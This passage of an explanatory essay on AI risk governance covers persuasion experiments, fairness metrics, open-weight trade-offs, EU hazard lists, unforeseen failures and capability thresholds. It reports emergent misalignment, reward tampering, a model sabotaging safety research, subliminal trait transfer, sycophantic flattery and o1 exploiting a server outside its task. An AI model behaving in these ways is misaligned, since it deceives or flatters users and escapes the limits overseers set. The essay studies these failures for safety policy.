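| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. They still did worse than that AI, but they matched an AI limited to their writing speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

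The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

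Random assignment and large samples make the evidence for an immediate effect fairly strong among paid volunteers chatting with strangers, so this part of the hazard is close to the risk category. How far AI could shift a national election is uncertain. Campaigns would have to persuade busy people to spend 14 minutes in a conversation, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

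### Manipulation, argument or benefit?

People who see manipulation in these results can point to what made the AI persuasive. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also seemed unable to notice falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that an automated fact-checker judged inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If influence is legitimate only when it works through a person's ability to judge reasons, persuading people with many claims they cannot check looks like manipulation.

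The same data support a more favourable reading. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants' ratings fell most for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it. Each fell by about 11.8 points, compared with 6.8 for feeling understood. This suggests that the AI persuaded people more through information than through charm. Some of the models were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and few people think that a canvasser manipulates voters merely by knowing many facts.

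Part of this dispute is factual. A longer list of claims may be more persuasive because each claim adds weight to the case, because the list is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or because listeners treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, but later ones might. If listeners do rely on the number of claims, people could still disagree about whether it is wrong to exploit that habit, since readers use the same shortcut when they trust a book because it has a long bibliography.

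The donation experiment makes it harder to call persuasion a harm. AI would raise about £147 more per 1,000 people than the canvassers did. Someone who thinks mainly of the children sees that as a benefit, while someone who thinks of the donors may see it as money they would have kept if left alone. The lack of an effect months later doesn't settle whether the persuasion was harmful, because it could mean either that donors had never really changed their minds or that the conversation left them free to decide differently next time.

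Another dispute is about power, which the average effect per conversation does not measure. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen wealthy campaigns, or the companies that decide which positions their models argue for. But they also suggest it could help small charities compete with large ones if it becomes cheap. They add that its overall effect depends on what it replaces, because much political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

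### Discrimination and fundamental rights

People can disagree about whether an AI system discriminates even when they have a complete record of its decisions. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to every applicant an AI system flags as likely to default, and everyone knows which applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by the system | 50 | 20 |
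| Flagged and would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 20% | 5% |

The bank can say that it treats the groups equally, because a flag is right 80% of the time in both. A reliable borrower in group A can answer that the bank is four times as likely to refuse her as it is to refuse a reliable borrower in group B. The system also catches 80% of the defaulters in each group. As long as the groups default at different rates and the system wrongly flags some people, no adjustment can make all three rates equal across the groups, so the bank has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

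European lawyers also disagree about whether rights violations should be measured on a scale at all. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by "risk", using the word much more loosely than Stirling does. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman) observes that the proposal for the Act dealt with threats to human rights that are difficult to quantify, rather than scientifically measurable threats of physical harm. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as interference with a fundamental right. On that definition, the bank may have harmed an applicant even if another lender gives her a better loan the next day, and benefits to other customers would not offset that harm.

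Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, object that the Act regulates AI in much the same way as toys and radio equipment. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly calls the Act's acceptance of some remaining risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". By contrast, *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* describes the Act's aim as a proportionate balance between the benefits of innovation and the protection of safety, health and fundamental rights. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a draft technical standard would use a single process to bring health, safety and rights to an "acceptable level of risk".

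The objection to scoring is convincing when it concerns the total, because one number can hide the fact that a single group suffers most of the interference. But it does not apply to all measurement, since nobody would have found the gap between 20% and 5% without figures for each group. Refusing to trade rights for money also does not avoid every trade-off, because rights can conflict with each other. For example, to check for racial discrimination, the bank may have to collect data on race that some applicants consider private.

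### Young workers' jobs

In employment, a dispute about causes can become mixed up with a dispute about values. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, of Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. AI may be doing work that firms used to give to beginners, but firms may also have cut junior hiring because borrowing became more expensive or because they had overhired a few years earlier. Better data on individual firms could help separate these explanations.

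Even the size of the harm depends on whether employment in the exposed jobs is compared with its earlier level or with employment among peers. A 19% gap with peers could mean that employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while employment among peers stayed at 100, or that it fell only to 97 while employment among peers grew to 120. In the first case many young people have lost work, but in the second they have mostly missed out on growth.

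Even if everyone agreed that AI had caused the whole gap, an economist might regard it as a normal downside of a technology that makes services cheaper, especially if the young people soon found other work. A trade unionist might object that young people lose out while customers and shareholders benefit. An employer might worry about where experienced staff will come from in ten years. The employer's worry includes a prediction that can be checked over time, but nobody can work out from employment figures how much a graduate's lost first job should count against lower prices for everyone else.

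### Opposite rankings from the same facts

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. It involves a trade-off between security and limiting the concentration of power. In persuasion, for example, open weights would weaken a company's control over which positions AI will argue for, but would also let a campaign remove any safeguard against false claims.

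In a hypothetical case, two advisers, Ana and Ben, have to rank three policies for a new model: keeping the weights private, sharing them with vetted organisations or publishing them. The amount of misuse would be uncertain in reality, but Ana and Ben accept the same invented forecasts.

| Policy | Serious misuses in ten years | Organisations able to adapt the model, out of 100 | Security score | Access score |
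|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Vetted | 3 | 55 | 70 | 55 |
| Published | 7 | 90 | 30 | 90 |

The security score starts at 100 and loses ten points for each misuse. The access score is the number of organisations. If w is the weight that an adviser gives to security, then

overall score = w × security + (1 − w) × access

Ana gives security 80% of the weight and Ben gives it 20%.

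| Policy | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 76 | 34 |
| Vetted | 67 | 58 |
| Published | 42 | 78 |

Their rankings are exactly opposite. They already agree about misuse, so more research on it would not reconcile them, but knowing where the answer changes would help. Publishing comes first if security gets less than about 47% of the weight, keeping the model weights private comes first above about 64%, and vetted access comes first in between.

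Weights also mean little unless the scale is known. If each misuse lowers the security score by five points instead of ten, the scores become 95 for private weights, 85 for vetted access and 65 for publishing. On the old scale, an adviser who gives security 60% of the weight would have chosen vetted access, with 64 points to 62 for private weights and 54 for publishing. On the new scale she chooses publishing, with 75 points to 73 for vetted access, though her stated weight and the forecasts are unchanged. Anyone who asks people how much they care about security therefore also has to say how much security is at stake.

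### Which hazards get onto the official list?

Officials make the same kind of judgement when they decide which hazards to consider, before anyone scores them. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four "systemic risks" that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

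Discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power appear only as examples that developers should consider when they look for further systemic risks. Persuasion is on the main list if it counts as "harmful manipulation", while the effects of open or closed models on power fall among the secondary examples. Jobs are covered at most indirectly, under economic security.

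Reasonable arguments support this selection. The four main hazards could cause sudden and severe damage, they depend closely on what the most capable models can do, and developers can test for some of the relevant abilities. Other laws already cover discrimination. But prioritising sudden, testable harms is itself a value judgement. Someone who thinks a slow transfer of power to a few companies would be worse than a large cyberattack could read the same evidence and put concentration of power first.

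The history of the AI Act shows how much such lists depend on who writes them. According to Smuha and Yeung, an expert group advised the Commission in 2019 to take a precautionary approach to unacceptable harms. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission ignored this advice and proposed just two categories, high-risk and not high-risk. Its 2021 proposal had four. The EU's member governments then sought exceptions for national security and research, while the European Parliament tried to widen some of the categories. New technology explains some of the changes, such as the rules for general-purpose models that followed the success of ChatGPT, but not an exception for national security, where a faulty system could harm people just as it could elsewhere. Yeung belonged to the expert group and Smuha coordinated it, so they are not neutral observers, but the changes they describe are on the public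 record.

Definitions can also narrow a list of harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that general management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. They prefer the safety standards for frontier AI because they think protecting life and physical integrity comes first. That definition easily covers a laboratory-made epidemic but not a company's growing political influence. The EU's rights agency, FRA, sees a similar problem in the AI Act. Drawing on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI, it warns in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that broad definitions of AI and of "high-risk" could create loopholes in the protection of rights.

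Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that calling anything a risk already assumes a view of what is undesirable. Fry draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, who says that some bad outcomes, such as poverty and the loss of biodiversity, have no clear common measure. Legislators should therefore give the public a reason for leaving a hazard out, as well as evidence about the hazards they include. They still have to set priorities, and some lists of hazards are better than others.

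### What would plural appraisal give a decision-maker?

Plural appraisal can produce the plural, conditional advice that Stirling recommends. Suppose a minister has to decide whether political campaigns may use persuasive chatbots. The options might be a ban, a requirement to tell voters they are talking to a machine, independent accuracy checks, or no new rules. Officials could use multicriteria mapping, as Stirling did for GM crops, with campaigners, voters, developers and canvassers, who could also add their own options.

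The wording of the question would also matter. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) lists questions a regulator might ask, from what would be best to whether a product is merely "not worse than current worst practice". These questions lead to different conclusions about campaign chatbots.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is it worse than what campaigns do now? | How accurate the chatbot is, compared with the canvassers and advertisements it replaces |
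| Is it tolerable? | Whether voters know that they are talking to a machine and can easily stop |
| What would be best? | Whether some other way of informing voters would do more good |
| Do we need it? | Whether campaigns already have enough ways to reach voters |

The minister would receive a ranking from each point of view, along with its assumptions and the points at which it would change. She would also learn where people with different values agree. Accuracy checks might appeal both to those who fear manipulation and to those who hope for better-informed voters, particularly since listeners in the experiments could not spot false claims for themselves. Someone who distrusts any official supervision of political speech would still object, and the report should record that objection instead of averaging it away. The minister would then have to make the choice herself and defend it as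 a political decision, without claiming that the science left her no alternative.

Critics of this approach say that it takes too long. Stirling replies that it could save time, because expert committees already spend hours negotiating a single interpretation when they could simply write down their differences. He bases this on his own experience of setting standards for toxic substances, not on a comparison of how long the two methods take. Interviewing many groups could easily take longer than asking one committee, so a government would need to set a deadline and limit the exercise to decisions important enough to justify it. Every month without rules on campaign chatbots also favours the campaigns that already use them, so an appraisal should treat waiting as one of the options and assess its effects.

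Plural advice could also be abused. *Keep it complex*, the Grantham Centre's account of a discussion among young researchers at Sheffield, records the worry that opening up decisions would create more opportunities for manipulation. A software company could send ten organisations that all favour the same policy, or give extreme scores to the options it dislikes. Stirling accepts that his methods cannot remove the effects of power, and claims only that they make those effects easier to see. It would help to publish who took part, who paid them and how each scored the options. Officials should also avoid counting rankings as votes, because the number of participating groups that hold a view depends on whom the officials invited.

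A more serious objection is that some apparent disagreements about values are mistakes about facts. Someone might oppose persuasive AI because she believes that one conversation changes opinions permanently, but in the follow-up survey about 85% of the effect had gone. A supporter might think that a label saying "written by AI" solves the problem, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. An appraisal should not treat these errors as differences in values. It has to correct them before it records anyone's ranking, and then ask whether the ranking has changed.

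Interested parties can gain by presenting a factual question as a disagreement about values, or the reverse. A developer whose model makes false claims might say that people see its answers differently, even though a fact-checker could settle the matter. A government might call a choice between security and access "evidence-based" to avoid defending its priorities. One way to expose both tactics is to ask each participant, before the evidence arrives, which findings would change their ranking. Ana might say that she would publish the weights if the forecast fell from seven serious misuses to two. If a new study then supports the lower figure and she still refuses, the forecast was not her real reason for withholding them.

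## What can be done about failures nobody has foreseen?

Ignorance, in Stirling's sense, concerns harms that nobody has thought of, so people cannot yet disagree about them and no estimate or appraisal can include them directly. Developers and governments can still search for these harms, and they can prefer decisions they could undo if the search misses one.

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into unimagined, imagined and observed ones. In their model, an event never returns to an earlier category, because people are assumed to record and remember everything they imagine. Real organisations forget some of the scenarios they imagine, especially when the people who wrote them leave.

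### Writing disasters down

Judging future dangers only by past ones, known as the Lucretius problem, misleads people even when nothing is changing. Suppose a town builds its flood wall as high as the biggest flood of the past 50 years. If the climate stays the same, the next 50 years are as likely as the past 50 to have the bigger flood, so the town has an even chance of seeing a flood top the wall in that time. The record of past failures is a worse guide for AI, because future systems will be more capable than the ones that produced it.

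American insurers already have to think about disasters with no precedent. A government programme on terrorism insurance asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No city has suffered such an attack, but an insurer can check which customers are in the path and add up their potential claims.

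Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, in a repeating process that they call dark speculation.

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to set the price of cover, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
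4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the figures, then starts again with a new story.

The formal model treats each type of catastrophe as a series of sudden losses that arrive at random. If λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss from each, then

expected annual loss = λ × ξ

Now consider an analyst who writes no scenarios, and who notices each imagined type of catastrophe with probability π. Compared with the agency's estimate, her total is too low on average by

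(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for every type of catastrophe that the agency has imagined. The figures below are invented.

| Type of event | Events per year | Average loss ($ million) | Expected annual loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents already observed | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Imagined scenario A | 0.01 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Imagined scenario B | 0.002 | 100,000 | 200 |

The agency's total is $500 million a year. If π is 25%, the other analyst on average counts $100 million of the $400 million from the imagined scenarios, so her total is $200 million.

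This result depends on the generous assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they had overestimated the frequency of each scenario tenfold, the true total would be $140 million, and the unimaginative analyst's estimate would be closer to it than the agency's. The model therefore shows what follows if underwriters can judge imagined events without bias, but provides no evidence that they can. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

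To guard against exaggeration, they want different people to write the stories and estimate the probabilities, because somebody who spends weeks writing about the end of the world may come to find it likely. Suppose a story describes a loss of $10 trillion. A probability of 1% a year would add $100 billion to the expected annual loss, which might persuade a regulator to ban the technology. If sceptical underwriters put the annual probability at one in a million, it would add $10 million. But the underwriters have no record of such events either, so their estimate is also a judgement. A hazard described in a scenario therefore belongs under uncertainty, not risk.

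The stories may be more useful than the numbers. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In their example, a terrorist asks a model for help with a nerve agent, and the authorities could respond to the request itself by watching laboratories that hold the necessary materials. Even without an accurate probability, an insurer can see that nobody is currently responsible for doing this.

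Some failures will still go unforeseen. The model excludes gradual losses by design, so it would miss a slow decline in people's ability to work without AI. Writers also tend to imagine variations on what they already know. Diverse teams can reduce this problem, but Carpenter and colleagues treat catastrophes nobody imagines as a remainder their process cannot estimate. They also point out that an AI system with harmful aims might choose actions humans had not thought of because nobody would be watching for them. Keeping some scenarios secret would help with that but would stop other organisations from learning from them.

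### Surprise or ignored warning?

Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether AI failures are really unforeseen. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. Afterwards, the model misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

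Before publishing, the team mixed its findings into a list of possible results and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising.

However, earlier work had come close to finding emergent misalignment. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could remove much of a model's safety training, and that even harmless examples could weaken it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that models trained to exploit easy loopholes occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward. So whether emergent misalignment was new depends on how an analyst words the list.

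| Entry on a list from 2024 | Does it cover emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|
| A model acts on aims that its developers did not intend | Yes |
| Fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training | Partly |
| Training on insecure code makes a model hostile in other conversations | Yes, but nobody appears to have written this entry |

People had worried for decades that machines might turn against them, so the surprise in emergent misalignment was its cause. A developer would have learned nothing about what to test from the broadest entry in a list of hazards. Lists of catastrophes often hide this kind of ignorance about causes. Carpenter and colleagues give disrupted infrastructure, damaged energy systems, biological attacks and military escalation as examples of catastrophe. Emergent misalignment could contribute to any of them without appearing on the list.

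Once people knew about the effect, they could look for it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour.

Another surprise followed in July 2025, when Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described "subliminal learning". They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, the share of its answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to about 60%. The effect depended on both models sharing a base model. Researchers already knew that a model trained on another's output can pick up more than the obvious content, and they had warned about hidden messages in training data. But here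 nobody had hidden a message, and a person reading the numbers would have found nothing to remove. This is a stronger example of ignorance than emergent misalignment because the usual precaution, filtering out bad content, did not address it.

Other failures had been foreseen, but people did not act on the warning. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Researchers had been measuring this tendency, called sycophancy, since at least 2022. Some of OpenAI's testers said before release that the model felt slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and it released the update. Even the Hugging Face attack had a small precedent. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model had got around a fault in a hacking challenge by exploiting a misconfigured server outside the intended task.

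Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Researchers publish thousands of papers about how AI could go wrong, so one nearly always resembles the latest failure. A fair assessment of the developer would also count the warnings about failures that never happened. If only five of 500 equally prominent warnings proved right, a developer who failed to act on one of the five was not necessarily careless. OpenAI had less excuse for releasing a sycophantic model, because its own testers had raised concerns about that specific model before its release.

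An ignored warning needs a different remedy from a true surprise. A company that overruled its testers could give them the power to delay a release. That power would not have helped anyone foresee subliminal learning, which researchers discovered only by running an unusual experiment.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War gives a rough idea of how much is missing from a list. Suppose a database contains 200 AI incidents, sorted into kinds, and 14 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

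chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (total incidents) = 14 / 200 = 7%

Of the 200 incidents, 14 are the only one of their kind, so each would have been new to someone who had seen just the other 199. If the next incident resembles a random draw from the same source, it has about a 7% chance of being a new kind. At that rate, there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the next ten incidents will be.

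The estimate is imprecise even under ideal conditions. If ten other kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%. There are larger problems with what the incidents represent.

Technology changes, so the next incident may not come from the same source as past ones. Suppose 150 of the 200 incidents involved chatbots and 50 involved newer agents, with no kind of incident common to both groups. If four of the single cases came from chatbots and ten from agents, the estimate is under 3% for chatbots and 20% for agents. The overall figure of 7% would be much too low for a company about to replace its chatbots with agents.

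The estimate can be almost anything from zero to 100%, depending on how analysts categorize the incidents. If they put all 14 single cases under "system did something unintended", no kind appears only once, and the estimate is zero. If they treat every incident as unique, it is 100%. Analysts should therefore fix the categories before they count, and make them narrow enough that each suggests a different test or repair.

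Most importantly, the method does not measure severity. The next new kind of incident could be harmless or disastrous. A kind that accounts for one in every 1,000 incidents has about an 82% chance of not appearing in a set of 200, and nothing in those 200 shows how much damage it would do.

Incomplete reporting also distorts the count. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites OECD research that found media coverage of AI incidents varies greatly between topics and over time. If journalists prefer new examples of a problem already in the news, familiar kinds of incident will fill the database and the estimate will be too low. A rising estimate is still worth investigating if the categories and the reporting have stayed the same.

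### Do developers look for unlisted hazards?

Developers' published policies contain little about searching for new hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage catastrophic dangers from their models, against 65 criteria. One criterion was a commitment to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm without working from a fixed list of harms. On this criterion, nine companies scored 0% and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that their testing might reveal new hazards, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones, but none of the three described a process designed to find them.

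Companies did slightly better on watching for new hazards after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for having an internal process. Meta also scored 75% for explaining how it would add a new hazard to its assessments, while ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. However, Meta's process starts only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss a model that helps with one important step.

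The scores measure what companies promise in these documents, not what they do. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in research published in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work outside the framework. Anthropic has also since replaced the version of its policy that they assessed. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped G42 write its framework.

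OpenAI's record is harder to justify. In an early version of its framework, the company made a team responsible for finding new categories of danger and acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed no longer included the commitment to look for new categories. A company can commit to searching for unforeseen dangers even though it cannot guarantee that it will find them. It could set aside a fixed number of hours before each release for testers who have not seen the official list, and name the person who must decide within a month whether to add what they find.

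### Monitoring, reversibility, flexibility and diversity

Searching will still miss some failures. The measures Stirling recommends under ignorance do not require knowing what will go wrong, but each has a drawback.

Monitoring should cover events that fit no existing category. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" but defines these with a short list. A public agency could also simply ask developers what happened that they did not expect. Xavier recommends that public bodies review incidents and near misses every three or six months, although nobody has tested the framework that includes this proposal.

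Useful reports are hard to find among false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system checks a million conversations a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If a new kind of failure occurs once a week, staff have to read about 7,000 false alarms to find it. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms make people trust a system less and want to relax its standards, and that without steady funding, monitoring turns into occasional check-ins. Companies also have a reason to underinvest because each pays the full cost of its own monitoring while its competitors share the benefits.

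Staged access to a model limits how many people an unexpected failure can hurt. It works best for common failures. If 10,000 people use a model every day for a week, a failure that happens on average once in 50,000 days of use has about a 75% chance of appearing. A failure that happens once in ten million days of use has only a 0.7% chance. Yet if 100 million people used the model every day, that rarer failure would happen about ten times a day. A week is also too short to reveal problems that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

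Delay also stops protecting the public once someone else offers an equivalent model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse along the way. But two researchers at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI did. Staging still gives a developer time to learn about its own model.

The flattering version of GPT-4o shows the value of being able to withdraw a model. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version within days because the model ran on its own servers and it still had the old one. Withdrawal becomes harder as people come to rely on a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. A hospital that had built its appointments system around a model would face worse problems if that model were withdrawn.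 Before coming to depend on a model, the hospital could practise working without it for a day, though this would delay some appointments.

Some decisions are hard to reverse even if the model is easy to switch off. Xavier therefore suggests classifying each public use of AI partly by how reversible its errors would be. A benefits office can correct a badly worded letter, but if it wrongly stops a family's payments and they lose their home, restoring the payments will not undo the harm.

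Flexibility means avoiding commitments that assume the current list of hazards is complete. A government might sign a two-year contract for an AI system instead of a ten-year one, and accept a higher price. In safety policies, however, flexibility can make promises meaningless. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025. Google DeepMind had named the kinds of evidence it would monitor after release, but later replaced them with a general reference to monitoring. A company can keep its choice of safeguards open and still commit firmly to a procedure, such as publishing a response within 30 days of any incident that fits none of its categories.

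Mengesha argues that current policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organisations would respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments file plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Someone has to imagine each scenario in advance, so the registry could not include a failure nobody has foreseen. But a plan for a stolen model might still be useful in another kind of emergency, because it could list whom to call and who has the authority to shut down a data centre.

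Using several different AI models limits the damage one unknown flaw can do. Suppose ten hospitals use AI, and each model has a 2% chance of an unforeseen failure in a given year. If all ten use the same model, there is a 2% chance each year that all of them are affected. If they use five models, with two hospitals on each, and the failures are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that some hospital is affected, but practically no chance that all of them are. The average number of affected hospitals is 0.2 a year in both cases. Diversity makes the worst case far less likely, but small failures become more frequent, and the hospitals have to maintain and secure five systems instead of one.

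The benefit depends on the models being different. Five products built on the same base model could share a flaw, and the owl experiment suggests they could also pass unwanted traits to one another through training data. A buyer should therefore check which base model each product uses, as well as who sells it.

Consulting people with different views also helps. *Resilience* (Carpenter, Folke and colleagues, 2009), a paper on environmental problems, describes a tendency to emphasise what people can compute and to stop asking about the rest. It recommends using a wide range of perspectives and models, and being open about conflicting views. For AI, this could mean paying nurses, teachers or fraud investigators to test a model, since they might notice problems that software engineers would miss. Somebody would also have to be paid to check their reports, most of which may turn out to be unimportant.

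### Can ignorance justify any policy?

Appeals to ignorance can seem to support whatever a person already wants. A campaigner can say that releasing a model might cause a disaster that nobody has imagined. A developer can reply that humanity might need the model to prevent some other disaster that nobody has imagined. Neither claim is a reason to release the model or to withhold it.

Companies can also use ignorance as a reason to leave a hazard out of their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere excludes self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on it lacks mature methods and clear theories. Immature research is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of the danger, but it does not show that the danger is small.

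The objection also has a mathematical form. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some versions of the precautionary principle, which give priority to avoiding the worst outcomes, conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases where people lack probabilities or cannot compare the outcomes. These proofs are a serious problem for anyone who wants precaution to be a complete decision rule, but they matter less to someone who treats reversibility as one consideration among several.

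Stirling (2016) defends precaution in this more modest sense. He argues that it steers innovation and need not involve a ban, and that it means taking time to gather more relevant information and consider more options. This answers part of the objection, because ignorance is then a reason to choose actions that help people notice and correct mistakes. It still doesn't show how much to spend on such actions.

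The possibility of unforeseen harm is a more convincing reason for caution when it rests on something people do know. Before anyone understood the damage to the ozone layer, chemists knew that CFCs were very stable, so any harm they caused would be slow to end. Similarly, a developer knows that it cannot recall published model weights, which is a reason for extra care even if nobody can say what surprises, good or bad, will follow. The same test applies to caution, because delay can also cause irreversible loss, as when a patient dies while a useful medical model is on hold.

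A break-even calculation can then show how likely an unforeseen failure must be for a policy to be worthwhile. Suppose staged access costs $2 million in delay and would prevent 90% of the damage from such a failure. If the failure would cost $100 million, staging pays for itself on average when the probability of failure is above about 2.2%. If it would cost $1 billion, the threshold is about 0.2%. Nobody knows the true probability, but an official can ask whether 0.2% is an unreasonably high estimate for a new and widely used system. A permanent ban that cost $500 million and prevented all the damage from a $1 billion failure would be worthwhile on average only if the probability were above 50%.

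The calculation fails if someone treats the possible loss as infinite, because any measure would then be justified, whatever its drawbacks. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators against this mistake. They say that an exercise ending in the destruction of the world does not by itself justify the strictest rules, and that whoever devises it should also consider how people would probably respond.

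## What follows for capability thresholds?

A developer has to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards long before anyone can measure the probability of a catastrophe. The leading developers do this with if-then rules based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer or a law requires more protection. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised that if a model's knowledge of biology could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company would introduce stricter protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

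The rule works only if a test score shows what the model can do, the ability makes harm more likely, and the safeguards prevent enough of that harm. Even the first condition is hard to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. No quick test measures this ability. Written tests come closest, but AI helped novices much more with written problems than with laboratory work.

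How much harm a model's abilities lead to depends on who uses it. Suppose one model scores 49% on a dangerous task and its developer offers it to 100 million people, while another scores 51% and only 500 vetted researchers can use it. A 50% threshold requires stronger safeguards only for the second model, although the first probably increases the danger more. Developers still prefer scores because they can obtain them before release, when there is no harm to count.

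### Limits on harm itself

Other industries often limit harm directly with risk thresholds, which set limits on how probable and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

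Test flights alone could not confirm that figure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 planes, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 800 years to log those hours. Engineers instead estimate the rate from the failure records of parts, as they do for reactors. If any one of three independent systems can keep a plane in the air, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Without such records for AI, developers could not show that a model met aviation's limit, even if they adopted it.

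Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using both kinds of threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much harm is acceptable. Analysts then model how a given ability could lead to that harm, and use the result to help choose the capability threshold. The company relies mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator will accept one additional biological attack per 1,000 years. Suppose also that an attacker's chance of success rises in a straight line with the model's test score, from zero at a score of 0 to one in 10,000 at a score of 50. The highest acceptable score then depends on how many people attempt an attack.

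| Attempts per year | Acceptable chance of success per attempt | Highest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 25 |
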